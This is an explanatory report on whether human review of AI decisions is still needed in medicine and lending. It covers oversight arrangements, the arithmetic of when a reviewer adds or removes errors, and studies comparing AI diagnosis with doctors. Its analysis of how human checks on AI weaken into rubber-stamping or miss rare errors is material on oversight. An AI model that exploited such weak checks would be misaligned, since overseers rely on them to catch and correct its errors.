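# Whether human judgement is still a necessary safeguard for AI decisions in healthcare and finance

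## What a human check on an AI decision is, and when it reduces errors

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to read scans and suggest diagnoses, banks use them to score and price loans, and insurers use them to approve or refuse treatment. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI in credit risk and underwriting (deciding whom to lend to and on what terms). The usual safeguard is a person who checks the model's output, and the law often requires one. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and British radiation rules require a human signature on every X-ray report.

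People disagree about whether a human check on AI decisions helps. Some think the check matters more as the stakes rise. Others think it does harm once the model is better than the person checking it, and a third group would have people supervise the whole system instead of checking single decisions. They disagree partly because "necessary" can mean several things. A hospital might need a person to make its diagnoses more accurate, to notice when the model is wrong, or to take responsibility for the result, and evidence about one of these needs doesn't settle the others.

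### Two decisions, from input to consequence

For example, a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough. A radiographer takes the image, and a model estimates the probability that it shows something abnormal. The system labels the image "abnormal" if that probability is above a set threshold and "normal" otherwise. A radiologist looks at the image and the label, then writes and signs a report. The family doctor then reassures the patient or orders more tests. An error can leave a cancer to grow or send a healthy person for a CT scan.

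People shape this decision before the radiologist is involved, because somebody chooses the threshold for flagging an image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report studies in which models flagged more than 99% of abnormal images. The trade-off was a specificity of only 28% to 67%, meaning that the models also flagged 33% to 72% of the normal images.

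When someone applies for a loan, a bank may use a model to estimate their chance of default from their income, debts and repayment history. The bank typically sets two cut-offs. It automatically approves applicants on the safe side of both and refuses those on the risky side of both, while a loan officer decides the cases in between. An error here is either a loan that goes bad or a refusal to someone who would have repaid.

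American credit law has long recognised both the mechanical and the human part of a decision. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", either alone or together with other information about them. It classes any method that fails its statistical tests as a "judgmental system".

### Where a person can step in

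People can first check a model during development. Before the X-ray model goes live, its developer may have radiologists grade its outputs, then use those grades to train the model or measure its performance. People who grade outputs this way are raters. A rater's mistake doesn't immediately affect any patient's diagnosis, but it can change thousands of diagnoses later. A reviewer checks a model's output on a live case, as a radiologist does before signing a report or a loan officer does when handling an application.

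People use "human in the loop" for both jobs, which causes confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to separate traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person supplies training data. The useful sense for hospitals and banks is the narrower one that a person must approve every decision before it takes effect.

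Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in the loop, who must approve a decision before it takes effect, to a gate. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the model acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. Banks commonly run fraud detection this way, with software blocking payments while staff monitor the alerts. The same employee can have both roles. A loan officer is a gate for applications that the model refers and a switch for automatic approvals, if the officer can see and stop them. So it makes little sense to ask whether a bank "has a human in the loop" without saying for which decision.

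An audit is a check further removed from the individual case. Nash and colleagues discuss a workflow in which the model would issue "normal" reports by itself and a doctor with doubts could ask for a radiologist's opinion. British law currently forbids this because a human must be the final signatory. If the law changed, hospitals would lose their ordinary way of finding mistakes, which is to compare one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the images the model passed as normal. Similarly, under Regulation B, a lender's scoring system keeps its legal status only if the lender periodically revalidates it.

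Audits are part of system-level oversight, which means testing, monitoring, limiting and stopping a model as a whole instead of approving each decision. So are setting the X-ray threshold and capping the size of automatic loans. Baum and Laux classify these as delayed or advance forms of on-the-loop control, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls them "over the loop", though the two agree fairly well on the substance. Someone working at this level changes how the model will treat future cases but usually acts too late to change the current one. *Data Governance* calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

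The last check is the appeal, in which a refused borrower asks for a person to look again, or a family doctor queries a report that doesn't fit the patient. Only people who know that something is wrong will appeal, so a borrower who got a loan too easily won't complain, and neither will a patient who was sent home after being wrongly told that their result was normal.

### When the judgement is subjective

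All of these checks depend on someone being able to tell a right output from a wrong one, which is easier for some outputs than others. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), compares two tasks using the same photograph. Someone can confirm at a glance that it shows a person driving, but deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes judgement and more time.

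In this report, a judgement is subjective when no agreed procedure settles it and competent experts can differ. Such a judgement isn't arbitrary, and some answers may still be plainly bad. Reading chest X-rays involves more subjective judgement than an outsider might expect, because radiologists have no standard definition of "normal". One expert may count stable changes in the lungs of an elderly patient with chronic disease as normal, while another may not. To deal with this, one study that Nash and colleagues cite created a separate class, "unremarkable", for images with minor findings.

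In lending, whether a borrower defaults is a fact, but the bank learns it late and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Other parts of the decision are subjective even in principle, such as whether an 8% chance of default is acceptable for this kind of customer. Whether to believe an applicant's account of last year's missed payments is a factual question, but the loan officer has no agreed procedure for answering it either. The answer depends on soft information, meaning what a person learns about a case that isn't in the recorded data. The legal term "judgmental system" doesn't reflect these distinctions, since it covers both a banker's hunch and a rigid formula that nobody has validated.

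Suppose the model labels the elderly patient's image "normal" and the radiologist changes it to "abnormal". The change corrects an error under one definition and introduces one under the other, so any figure for a reviewer's accuracy depends on which definition was used to set the correct answers.

### The arithmetic of review

Where there is an answer key, simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer lowers the error rate. Take a yes-or-no decision and three quantities:

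- *e*, the model's error rate;
- *c*, the catch rate, or the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

After review, two kinds of error remain. The reviewer misses some of the model's errors, a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and spoils some of its correct outputs, a fraction (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

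*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Review breaks even when the model's error rate *e* equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), and it increases errors when *e* is lower than that.

Consider a reviewer who catches half of the model's errors and wrongly overrides only 2% of its correct outputs. That sounds like a careful person. Per 1,000 cases, the results are:

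| Model's error rate | Errors caught | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 4.4% |
| about 3.8% (break-even) | 19.2 | 19.2 | about 3.8% |
| 1% | 5 | 19.8 | 2.48% |

With the 10% model, the reviewer lowers the error rate by nearly a third. With the 1% model, the same reviewer, working just as well, makes the error rate two and a half times as high, because a good model leaves few errors to catch and many correct outputs to wrongly change. However good the model gets, the error rate after this person's review never drops below 2%.

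When a reviewer decides without using the model's answer, and is equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong, the formula implies that review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives the same condition for whatever subset of cases a system hands to a person. In its environmental case study, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%.

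But a reviewer doesn't need to be more accurate than the model overall to be useful, because usefulness depends on the ratio of *f* to *c*. A loan officer who would be a mediocre judge of 1,000 applications may still know that one applicant's employer closed last week, and can correct that case while leaving the others alone. An excellent radiologist adds little if radiologists misread the same images as the model.

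Which cases the reviewer sees also matters. Suppose the 1% model can flag the 10% of cases in which its confidence is lowest, and that 8 of its 10 errors per 1,000 cases are among them. The error rate among flagged cases is then 8%, well above break-even. If the reviewer sees only those cases, the overall error rate falls to about 0.8%, whereas reviewing everything raises it to 2.48%. This works only if the model's errors are concentrated in its low-confidence cases.

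Counting errors also leaves out what they cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes this: a review is worth paying for when it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs £40 and a wrong loan decision costs £5,000, the error rate must drop by more than 0.8 percentage points. Reviewing the 10% model meets that threshold, with a drop of 3.2 points, but reviewing the 5% model lowers the rate by only 0.6. If a wrong decision cost £10,000, both reviews would be worth paying for. Larger losses therefore justify spending more on a check that reduces errors, but under this rule a check that adds errors is never worth paying for.

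That last conclusion depends on all errors being equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If all the 1% model's errors are missed cancers and all the errors the reviewer adds are needless recalls, then per 1,000 patients the reviewer finds 5 cancers the model missed and recalls about 20 healthy people. The error rate rises, but most people would accept that trade, which is worthwhile whenever a missed cancer is more than about four times as bad as a needless recall.

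### What the formula takes for granted

The table's biggest assumption, that *c* and *f* stay fixed as the model improves, is probably wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system seldom errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) likewise says that inspectors in general miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

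If the catch rate in the example fell from 50% to 20% and nothing else changed, break-even would rise from 3.8% to about 9%, so review would stop reducing errors much sooner as the model improved. But a reviewer who has stopped looking hard may also override less. With a catch rate of 20% and a false override rate of 0.5%, break-even drops to about 2.4%. If the reviewer approves everything, both rates are zero, and the check adds cost without changing any decisions. It therefore isn't obvious whether less careful review raises or lowers break-even, and one has to measure both rates at the accuracy of the model in use.

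Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers the catch rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate, raises the false override rate.

Rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one in a yes-or-no decision, but a reviewer who rejects one of twenty possible diagnoses still has to find the correct one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the model had low confidence and showed them its two leading answers. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was incorrect, so they could tell the difference only weakly. When they rejected an incorrect suggestion, they still got the answer right only 28.9% of the time. The questions were chosen to be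 hard and the participants weren't doctors or bankers at work, so the figures shouldn't be applied to a clinic. They do show why a catch rate has to count only the errors that people correct.

How well a person can check an AI decision also depends on the form of the output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that people can sensibly oversee a narrow tool because it supplies a score of known accuracy and they add context that the tool lacks. When a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis, the work is no longer divided this way, and to find an error the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out again. A loan officer with a credit score is in the first position, while a doctor reading a model's fluent, page-long case for a diagnosis is closer to the second. There is little reason to expect them to catch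 errors at the same rate.

### Better than what?

The formula compares the reviewed decision with the model alone, but that isn't the only reasonable comparison. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and model together do better than the model alone, or they do no worse than the person unaided. In their experiment, physicians working with the model failed the first standard while the model was reliable and the second once it malfunctioned.

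The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose a radiologist errs on 8% of images unaided, a model errs on 1%, and the pair errs on 2.48%. The pair clearly meets the second standard, because patients are much safer than with the radiologist alone, but it fails the first, because removing the radiologist would eliminate more than half of the remaining errors.

Which standard to apply depends on what would happen otherwise. A British hospital can't legally let a model sign X-ray reports, so its alternative to a radiologist working with a model is a radiologist working alone, and the second standard applies. A bank that already approves most loans automatically is deciding whether to add a person to a model that runs without one, so the first standard applies.

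## The view that human judgement matters more as the stakes rise

In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, set out what doctors should still do as AI improves in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. The AMA accepts that individual tasks will change and says it isn't trying to preserve all of them, but it argues that clinical judgement "becomes increasingly important" as technology takes over more of the information processing. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Two months earlier the AMA had opposed letting AI replace physician review when insurers decide whether to cover a treatment.

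The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors, has held since 2024 that AI should support doctors' decisions and not replace them. It repeated this in a new ethics paper (ACP, 2026). Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) summarises the reasons: AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their individual values over time or form a therapeutic relationship with them. The ACP also wants duties of transparency, disclosure and fairness to grow with clinical risk.

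Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when it has a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he writes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that doctors bring many other things to a consultation, and patients will probably go on valuing them.

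Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that a clinician should still choose the treatment and be responsible for that choice. Their commentary appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News describes it in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

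In finance, the closest equivalent comes from regulators. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Singapore's financial regulator has proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers answerable for AI decisions in lending, risk and fraud. This proposal is more about responsibility than about checking decisions, since a board can answer for a lending model without looking at an application. Malaysia's proposed right to human review is closer to the doctors' position, because the reviewer would need the authority and competence to overrule the AI.

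Wachter, Parsons and Rodman don't claim that doctors diagnose more accurately than AI, so they must justify a human check on other grounds.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

The person may have information about the case that the model lacks. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in neurological intensive care, gives an example in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. More than once, a patient's scans and score on a standard scale of consciousness showed no change, but Ackerson felt that something was wrong and acted on it. Ackerson believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome each time.

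Such stories can mislead because people tend to remember the instincts that proved right. To find out whether instinct helps, a hospital would also have to count the times a clinician had the same feeling, intervened and found nothing wrong.

The World Economic Forum article cites a study that did count both correct and wrong overrides. Radiologists read more than 32,000 scans alongside an AI tool, overrode it in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That is roughly 570 correct overrides and 70 wrong ones, so review removed about eight errors for each one it added. This is good evidence that review can help, but weaker evidence for the argument from missing knowledge, because the radiologists saw the same scans as the tool and may simply have read some of them better.

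Wachter argues that AI needs a doctor to draw out a patient's symptoms, because patients usually don't know which ones matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One of them read about the worst headache of the patient's life and told the AI about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a test in which Google's AMIE system questioned actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated its questioning about the main complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors.

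Their criticism of the Oxford study is fair, but an actor can report only what is in the script. Neither study covers Ackerson's situation, in which a clinician notices something that nobody has recorded.

Even if clinicians notice such things, they don't necessarily need to make the final decision. A nurse who sees that a patient looks worse can enter that in the record, where the model can use it. A loan officer can likewise record that an applicant is about to start a better job. That leaves hunches that nobody can put into words. Some are probably valuable, but it's hard to know which without tracking how often they turn out to be right.

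### Choices that depend on values

Parsons and Rodman argue that many treatment decisions have no correct answer, because someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should accept. Suppose two 80-year-olds have the same cancer, but one wants the best chance of living five more years and the other wants to feel well for a wedding in the spring. The right treatment could easily be different for each of them.

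Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". If so, a study that scores doctors against treatment guidelines will count some of their best decisions as false overrides. But a doctor could defend almost any override as a response to the patient's circumstances, so the argument needs an independent test, such as whether patients later say they got the treatment they wanted.

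These values also belong to the patient. That is a strong reason to ask what the patient wants, but a weaker reason to have a doctor decide, since a model can ask too. The ACP replies that a model can't appreciate someone's values over time. This seems most convincing when a family doctor has known the patient for many years. But patients often face their highest-stakes decisions in an emergency department, with a doctor they have just met.

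In finance the argument applies better to advice than to loan approval. A customer choosing between lower monthly payments and a lower total cost is in much the same position as the patient. A bank deciding whether to lend is mostly applying its own appetite for risk, which its cut-offs already reflect.

### Irreversible and repeated harm

Whyte's chest-pain example appeals to the fear of a mistake that nobody can undo. The risk of such a mistake is a good reason to check a decision before it takes effect. An appeal can't help a patient who has died, whereas a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan can appeal or apply elsewhere.

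People make irreversible mistakes too. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. Human clinicians presumably made most of those errors. Waiting for a person can also do irreversible harm, particularly to someone with chest pain. So whether the doctor is the better choice in Whyte's emergency department depends partly on how often the doctor and the model are each wrong, and how long the patient would wait for each.

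A more distinctive problem with AI is that a model's blind spot affects patients everywhere the model is used, not just one doctor's patients. Suppose a model always misses a type of tumour that appears in one scan in 10,000, and hospitals use it on a million scans a year. It will miss 100 tumours a year. If 200 radiologists share the work equally, each will see one of these tumours about every two years. They might save some of those patients, but none of them would see enough cases to recognise the pattern, so someone would have to pool the results.

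The AMA seems to recognise this. Its June 2026 policy calls for annual reviews of the AI tools that insurers use, and an audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. In October, the AMA published a framework under which AI agents would have to earn their authority, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. A system that can earn authority might eventually earn enough to act alone, which is in slight tension with Whyte's insistence on a doctor in the loop, although he began his statement with "As it is today".

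### Someone to answer for the result

Parsons and Rodman think the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for what follows. They say this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome, so a doctor who signs whatever the model produces would not meet their standard.

People who hold this view claim that those who will have to answer for a result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That may be true, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. For example, a doctor who fears blame may order tests that the patient doesn't need.

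The medical profession isn't entirely comfortable with being held responsible for the outcome either. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. One of the AMA's examples is a system that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify. It would be unfair to blame the doctor in that case, but a doctor who can't verify the inputs is a weak safeguard against errors in them.

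The owner does not have to be a clinician either. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a model bill that would let American states license a company to provide care through AI without a person supervising each case.

### Why higher stakes don't settle the matter

Even if all of these arguments have some force, it doesn't follow that a person should check a decision because the stakes are high. The error formula from the previous section shows why, once it includes costs. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, meaning a model error that the reviewer leaves in place, and let *V* be the cost of a false override. With error rate *e*, catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*, review reduces the total harm only if

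*ecM* > (1 − *e*)*fV*,

or equivalently if

*M*/*V* > (1 − *e*)*f*/(*ec*).

The previous section's model had a 1% error rate, and its reviewer caught 50% of the errors and wrongly overrode 2% of the correct outputs. With those figures, the right-hand side is about 4, the same ratio that applied there to missed cancers and needless recalls. If the stakes rise tenfold for both kinds of mistake, *M*/*V* and the answer stay the same.

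A model might read head scans after a fall and clear patients to go home. If it misses a bleed, the patient may die. If the doctor wrongly overrides a correct all-clear, the patient spends a night under observation and perhaps has a second scan. The first mistake is far more than four times as bad as the second, so this reviewer is worth having.

When a model sets the dose of a blood thinner, the stakes are about as high as in the first case, but an error in either direction can be fatal, because too much of the drug can cause a bleed and too little can allow a clot. A wrong dose is about equally dangerous whether the model or the doctor chose it, so *M*/*V* is close to 1 and the same reviewer does more harm than good.

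Lending works the same way. Suppose a model approves loans, 1% of which would go bad, and this reviewer checks the approvals. The reviewer stops half of the bad loans and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. With invented but plausible figures for what the bank loses:

| Loan | Loss on a bad loan | Profit lost by refusing a good borrower | Ratio | Effect of review, per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
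| £10,000, unsecured | £6,000 | £800 | 7.5 | £14 gained |
| £100,000, unsecured | £60,000 | £8,000 | 7.5 | £142 gained |
| £10,000, secured | £1,500 | £1,000 | 1.5 | £12 lost |
| £100,000, secured | £15,000 | £10,000 | 1.5 | £123 lost |

Higher stakes multiply the effect of a check, whether that effect is good or bad. A bank can recover much of a bad secured loan by selling the borrower's asset, so approving a bad loan and rejecting a good one cost it similar amounts. Reviewing these loans loses money, and reviewing the larger ones loses ten times as much. For unsecured loans, at the earlier price of £40 a review, checking the large loan is clearly worthwhile but checking the small one isn't.

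These figures count only the bank's losses. A borrower who can't get a loan might be unable to buy a house, and one who gets a loan they can't repay might lose their home. A consumer body that counted those losses could judge the same reviewer differently from the bank.

Supporters of human review could object that the rates depend on the stakes. A doctor may look harder when a life is at risk, but anxiety about missing something may also lead to more false alarms. If the catch rate rose to 80% and the false override rate to 5%, a missed error would have to do about six times as much harm as a false override for review to be worthwhile, so the extra vigilance would make review harder to justify.

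A better objection is that high-stakes cases are often the unusual ones, where the model errs more. Parsons and Rodman note that real patients frequently fall outside the groups that researchers studied, because they have several illnesses at once or difficult social circumstances. If the model's error rate for such patients were 5% and the original reviewer did as well on them as on other patients, review would be worthwhile even if a missed error did slightly less harm than a false override. I think this is the best accuracy-based argument for the doctors' view, but it depends on the cases being difficult, and a high-stakes decision such as the blood-thinner dose may be a routine calculation.

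Someone who believes that a person must be responsible for every serious decision can accept all of this arithmetic and still want a doctor to review each one. But where review causes more harm than it prevents, keeping it for that reason would make patients' health worse.

High stakes can justify extra checking, but the check could be a blood test, a repeat scan or a second model instead of a person, and the same formula applies to each. A second model may be cheaper than a radiologist and more accurate on average. But if both models learned from the same images, they may miss the same cancers, and a less accurate radiologist who makes different mistakes could be the better choice.

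## The view that human review does harm once the model is better

Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who defended AI's questioning of patients against Wachter, also think that doctors who check AI will soon make care worse. They make this case with Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Wachter had argued that doctors using AI would provide the best care, and that care from AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to do better than doctors using AI at cognitive work such as diagnosis and prescribing.

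### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Generative AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A person who steps in to correct its errors will probably lower its performance.
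3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills.
4. So autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", in the words that Axios quotes.

The conclusion depends heavily on step 2. Even if AI were better at all five tasks, a less accurate doctor could improve the results by catching enough of its errors and leaving its correct answers alone. Emanuel and colleagues think people rarely manage this and cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person to a better AI made the results worse.

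Two of the four, Neal and Vinod Khosla, have money at stake. Neal runs Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes Neal as saying that Curai, a virtual primary care company, set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the evidence. The AMA's members also have an interest, since the argument is about replacing some of their work. Vinod Khosla's *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* asks more modestly for a willingness to experiment with care that puts AI in control.

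The JAMA article also has substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, and in a few recent studies doctors did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with atypical features. Language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the article exempts radiology from its argument, because AI alone hasn't yet reliably beaten doctors there.

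### AI alone against doctors alone

Google compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 consultations with actors playing patients. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors. AMIE ran on a version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The consultations were by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors and stopped them from seeing or hearing the patient.

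The gap was much larger when OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, was tested on 377 complex cases. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of them, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The comparison appears to reuse the internists' answers from an earlier Google study, which also tested 20 internists on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In that study, doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top ten in 44% of cases. A doctor with the right disease on the list can often order a test for it, so the 15.9% figure probably understates how well doctors would do in practice.

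Microsoft's test let doctors and AI gather information for themselves. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 published cases from the same journal into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has one model act as a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis. Running on o3, it got about 80% of cases right, with test costs 19% below the doctors'. But o3 without the orchestrator got 78.6%, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model.

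The 21 doctors in that test, all generalists, worked on the 56 newest cases. They averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. Microsoft barred them from search engines and other online sources because the answers are published online, and they had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. Doctors normally use such help when a case puzzles them.

An updated version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, removed part of this handicap. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that doctors with reference materials got 36.1% of the published cases right, compared with 83.2% for Microsoft's system. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, gives 22% as the bottom of the doctors' range, presumably for those without references. If so, reference materials closed about 14 points of a 61-point gap. WFMD's *Microsoft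 AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors still weren't specialists working together. A generalist would normally refer a patient with such a difficult case, so a hospital team might be a fairer comparison.

In another 2026 *Science* paper, Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the real cases of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the team graded diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and that the model saw only the records available at the time. At triage, o1 was exactly or nearly right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%, a difference of about nine patients. With more information, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%. The Slop News reports that this later gap wasn't statistically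 significant.

This is better evidence than a published puzzle, although o1 read only text and the researchers tested second opinions, not treatment. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". He is also one of the two doctors who argue that a clinician should still choose the treatment, so one can accept the diagnostic results without accepting Emanuel's conclusion. One result in the same paper counts somewhat against Rodman's position. On five written cases about managing patients, o1 scored 89%, while doctors who could use search engines and their other usual resources scored 34%.

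Most of these models are now old, but *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) included much newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. It compared a clinical system called Doctorina, four general-purpose models and eight doctors on 150 synthetic primary care consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference answer 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the doctors. Kimi K3 came second on diagnosis, and Opus 5 narrowly led on management. The doctors also scored lower on choosing tests and initial treatment, but none of the patients were real.

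The diagnostic results, which use slightly different definitions of a correct answer, are:

| AI system | Cases | Doctors | AI correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (PaLM 2) | 159 consultations with actors | 20 in primary care, by text chat | 78% | 66% |
| o3 | 377 complex cases (302 for doctors) | 20 internists | 60% | 15.9% |
| Microsoft's orchestrator (o3), 2025 | 304 published cases (56 for doctors) | 21 generalists, no references | 80% | 20% |
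| Microsoft's orchestrator, 2026 | Difficult published cases | Generalists with references | 83% | 36% |
| Microsoft's orchestrator, 2026 | Emergency admission records | Generalists | 80% | 47% |
| o1 | 76 real emergency cases, at triage | 2 experienced doctors | 67% | 55% |
| Doctorina | 150 synthetic consultations | 8 doctors | 82% | 57% |

AI outperformed the doctors in every comparison, and the handicaps on the doctors probably don't fully explain its lead. The lead was largest on cases that a journal had published because they were difficult and instructive. It was generally smaller on more ordinary cases, though Doctorina's was still large, at 25 points. The ordinary cases matter more to a hospital deciding whether to let AI work alone, because they make up most of its work.

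### From better answers to better care

Unlike the diagnostic comparisons, a 2023 randomised trial of insulin dosing let AI treat patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI reached the optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from doctors. Software can adjust a dose far more often than a clinic can see a patient, so the faster result may have come more from availability than from better judgement. Patients benefit either way, but the result is weak evidence of how well AI would make harder treatment decisions.

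Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that improving a measurable step of care often doesn't make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI support tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it isn't direct evidence against AI working alone, but it shows why a hospital shouldn't infer better health from better scores. Emanuel accepts the need for real-world studies and argues that regulatory, liability and payment rules are holding them back.

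Some evidence also suggests that AI isn't ready to take every case. In an April 2026 study of 21 models, described by M3 Global Research, the models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a comparison in virtual urgent care where the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. A model that declines cases it can't handle reliably is safer than one that always answers, but a clinic using it would still need doctors for about a fifth of those patients.

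Emanuel and colleagues reply that tests of old models, often not tailored to the task, understate what AI can do. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, and an old model's win over doctors still counts if newer models are better. But the same reasoning weakens their evidence on doctors working with AI. Doctors might trust a newer model more, or find its mistakes harder to spot, so an experiment with an old model is a poor guide to what a doctor would add to a new one.

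### Why a doctor might make a better model worse

Emanuel and colleagues put much of the blame on algorithm aversion. By their count, it appears in about 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly trained experts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do, and chose whether to stake a bonus on human forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

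A doctor who has seen a model miss a cancer might similarly start overriding its correct answers. But the 75% figure is the share of studies in which aversion appeared, not the share of correct answers that doctors override. Doctors who aren't averse to algorithms can also add errors, because they can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Showing doctors the model's track record might overcome their distrust, but it won't help them recognise a particular mistake.

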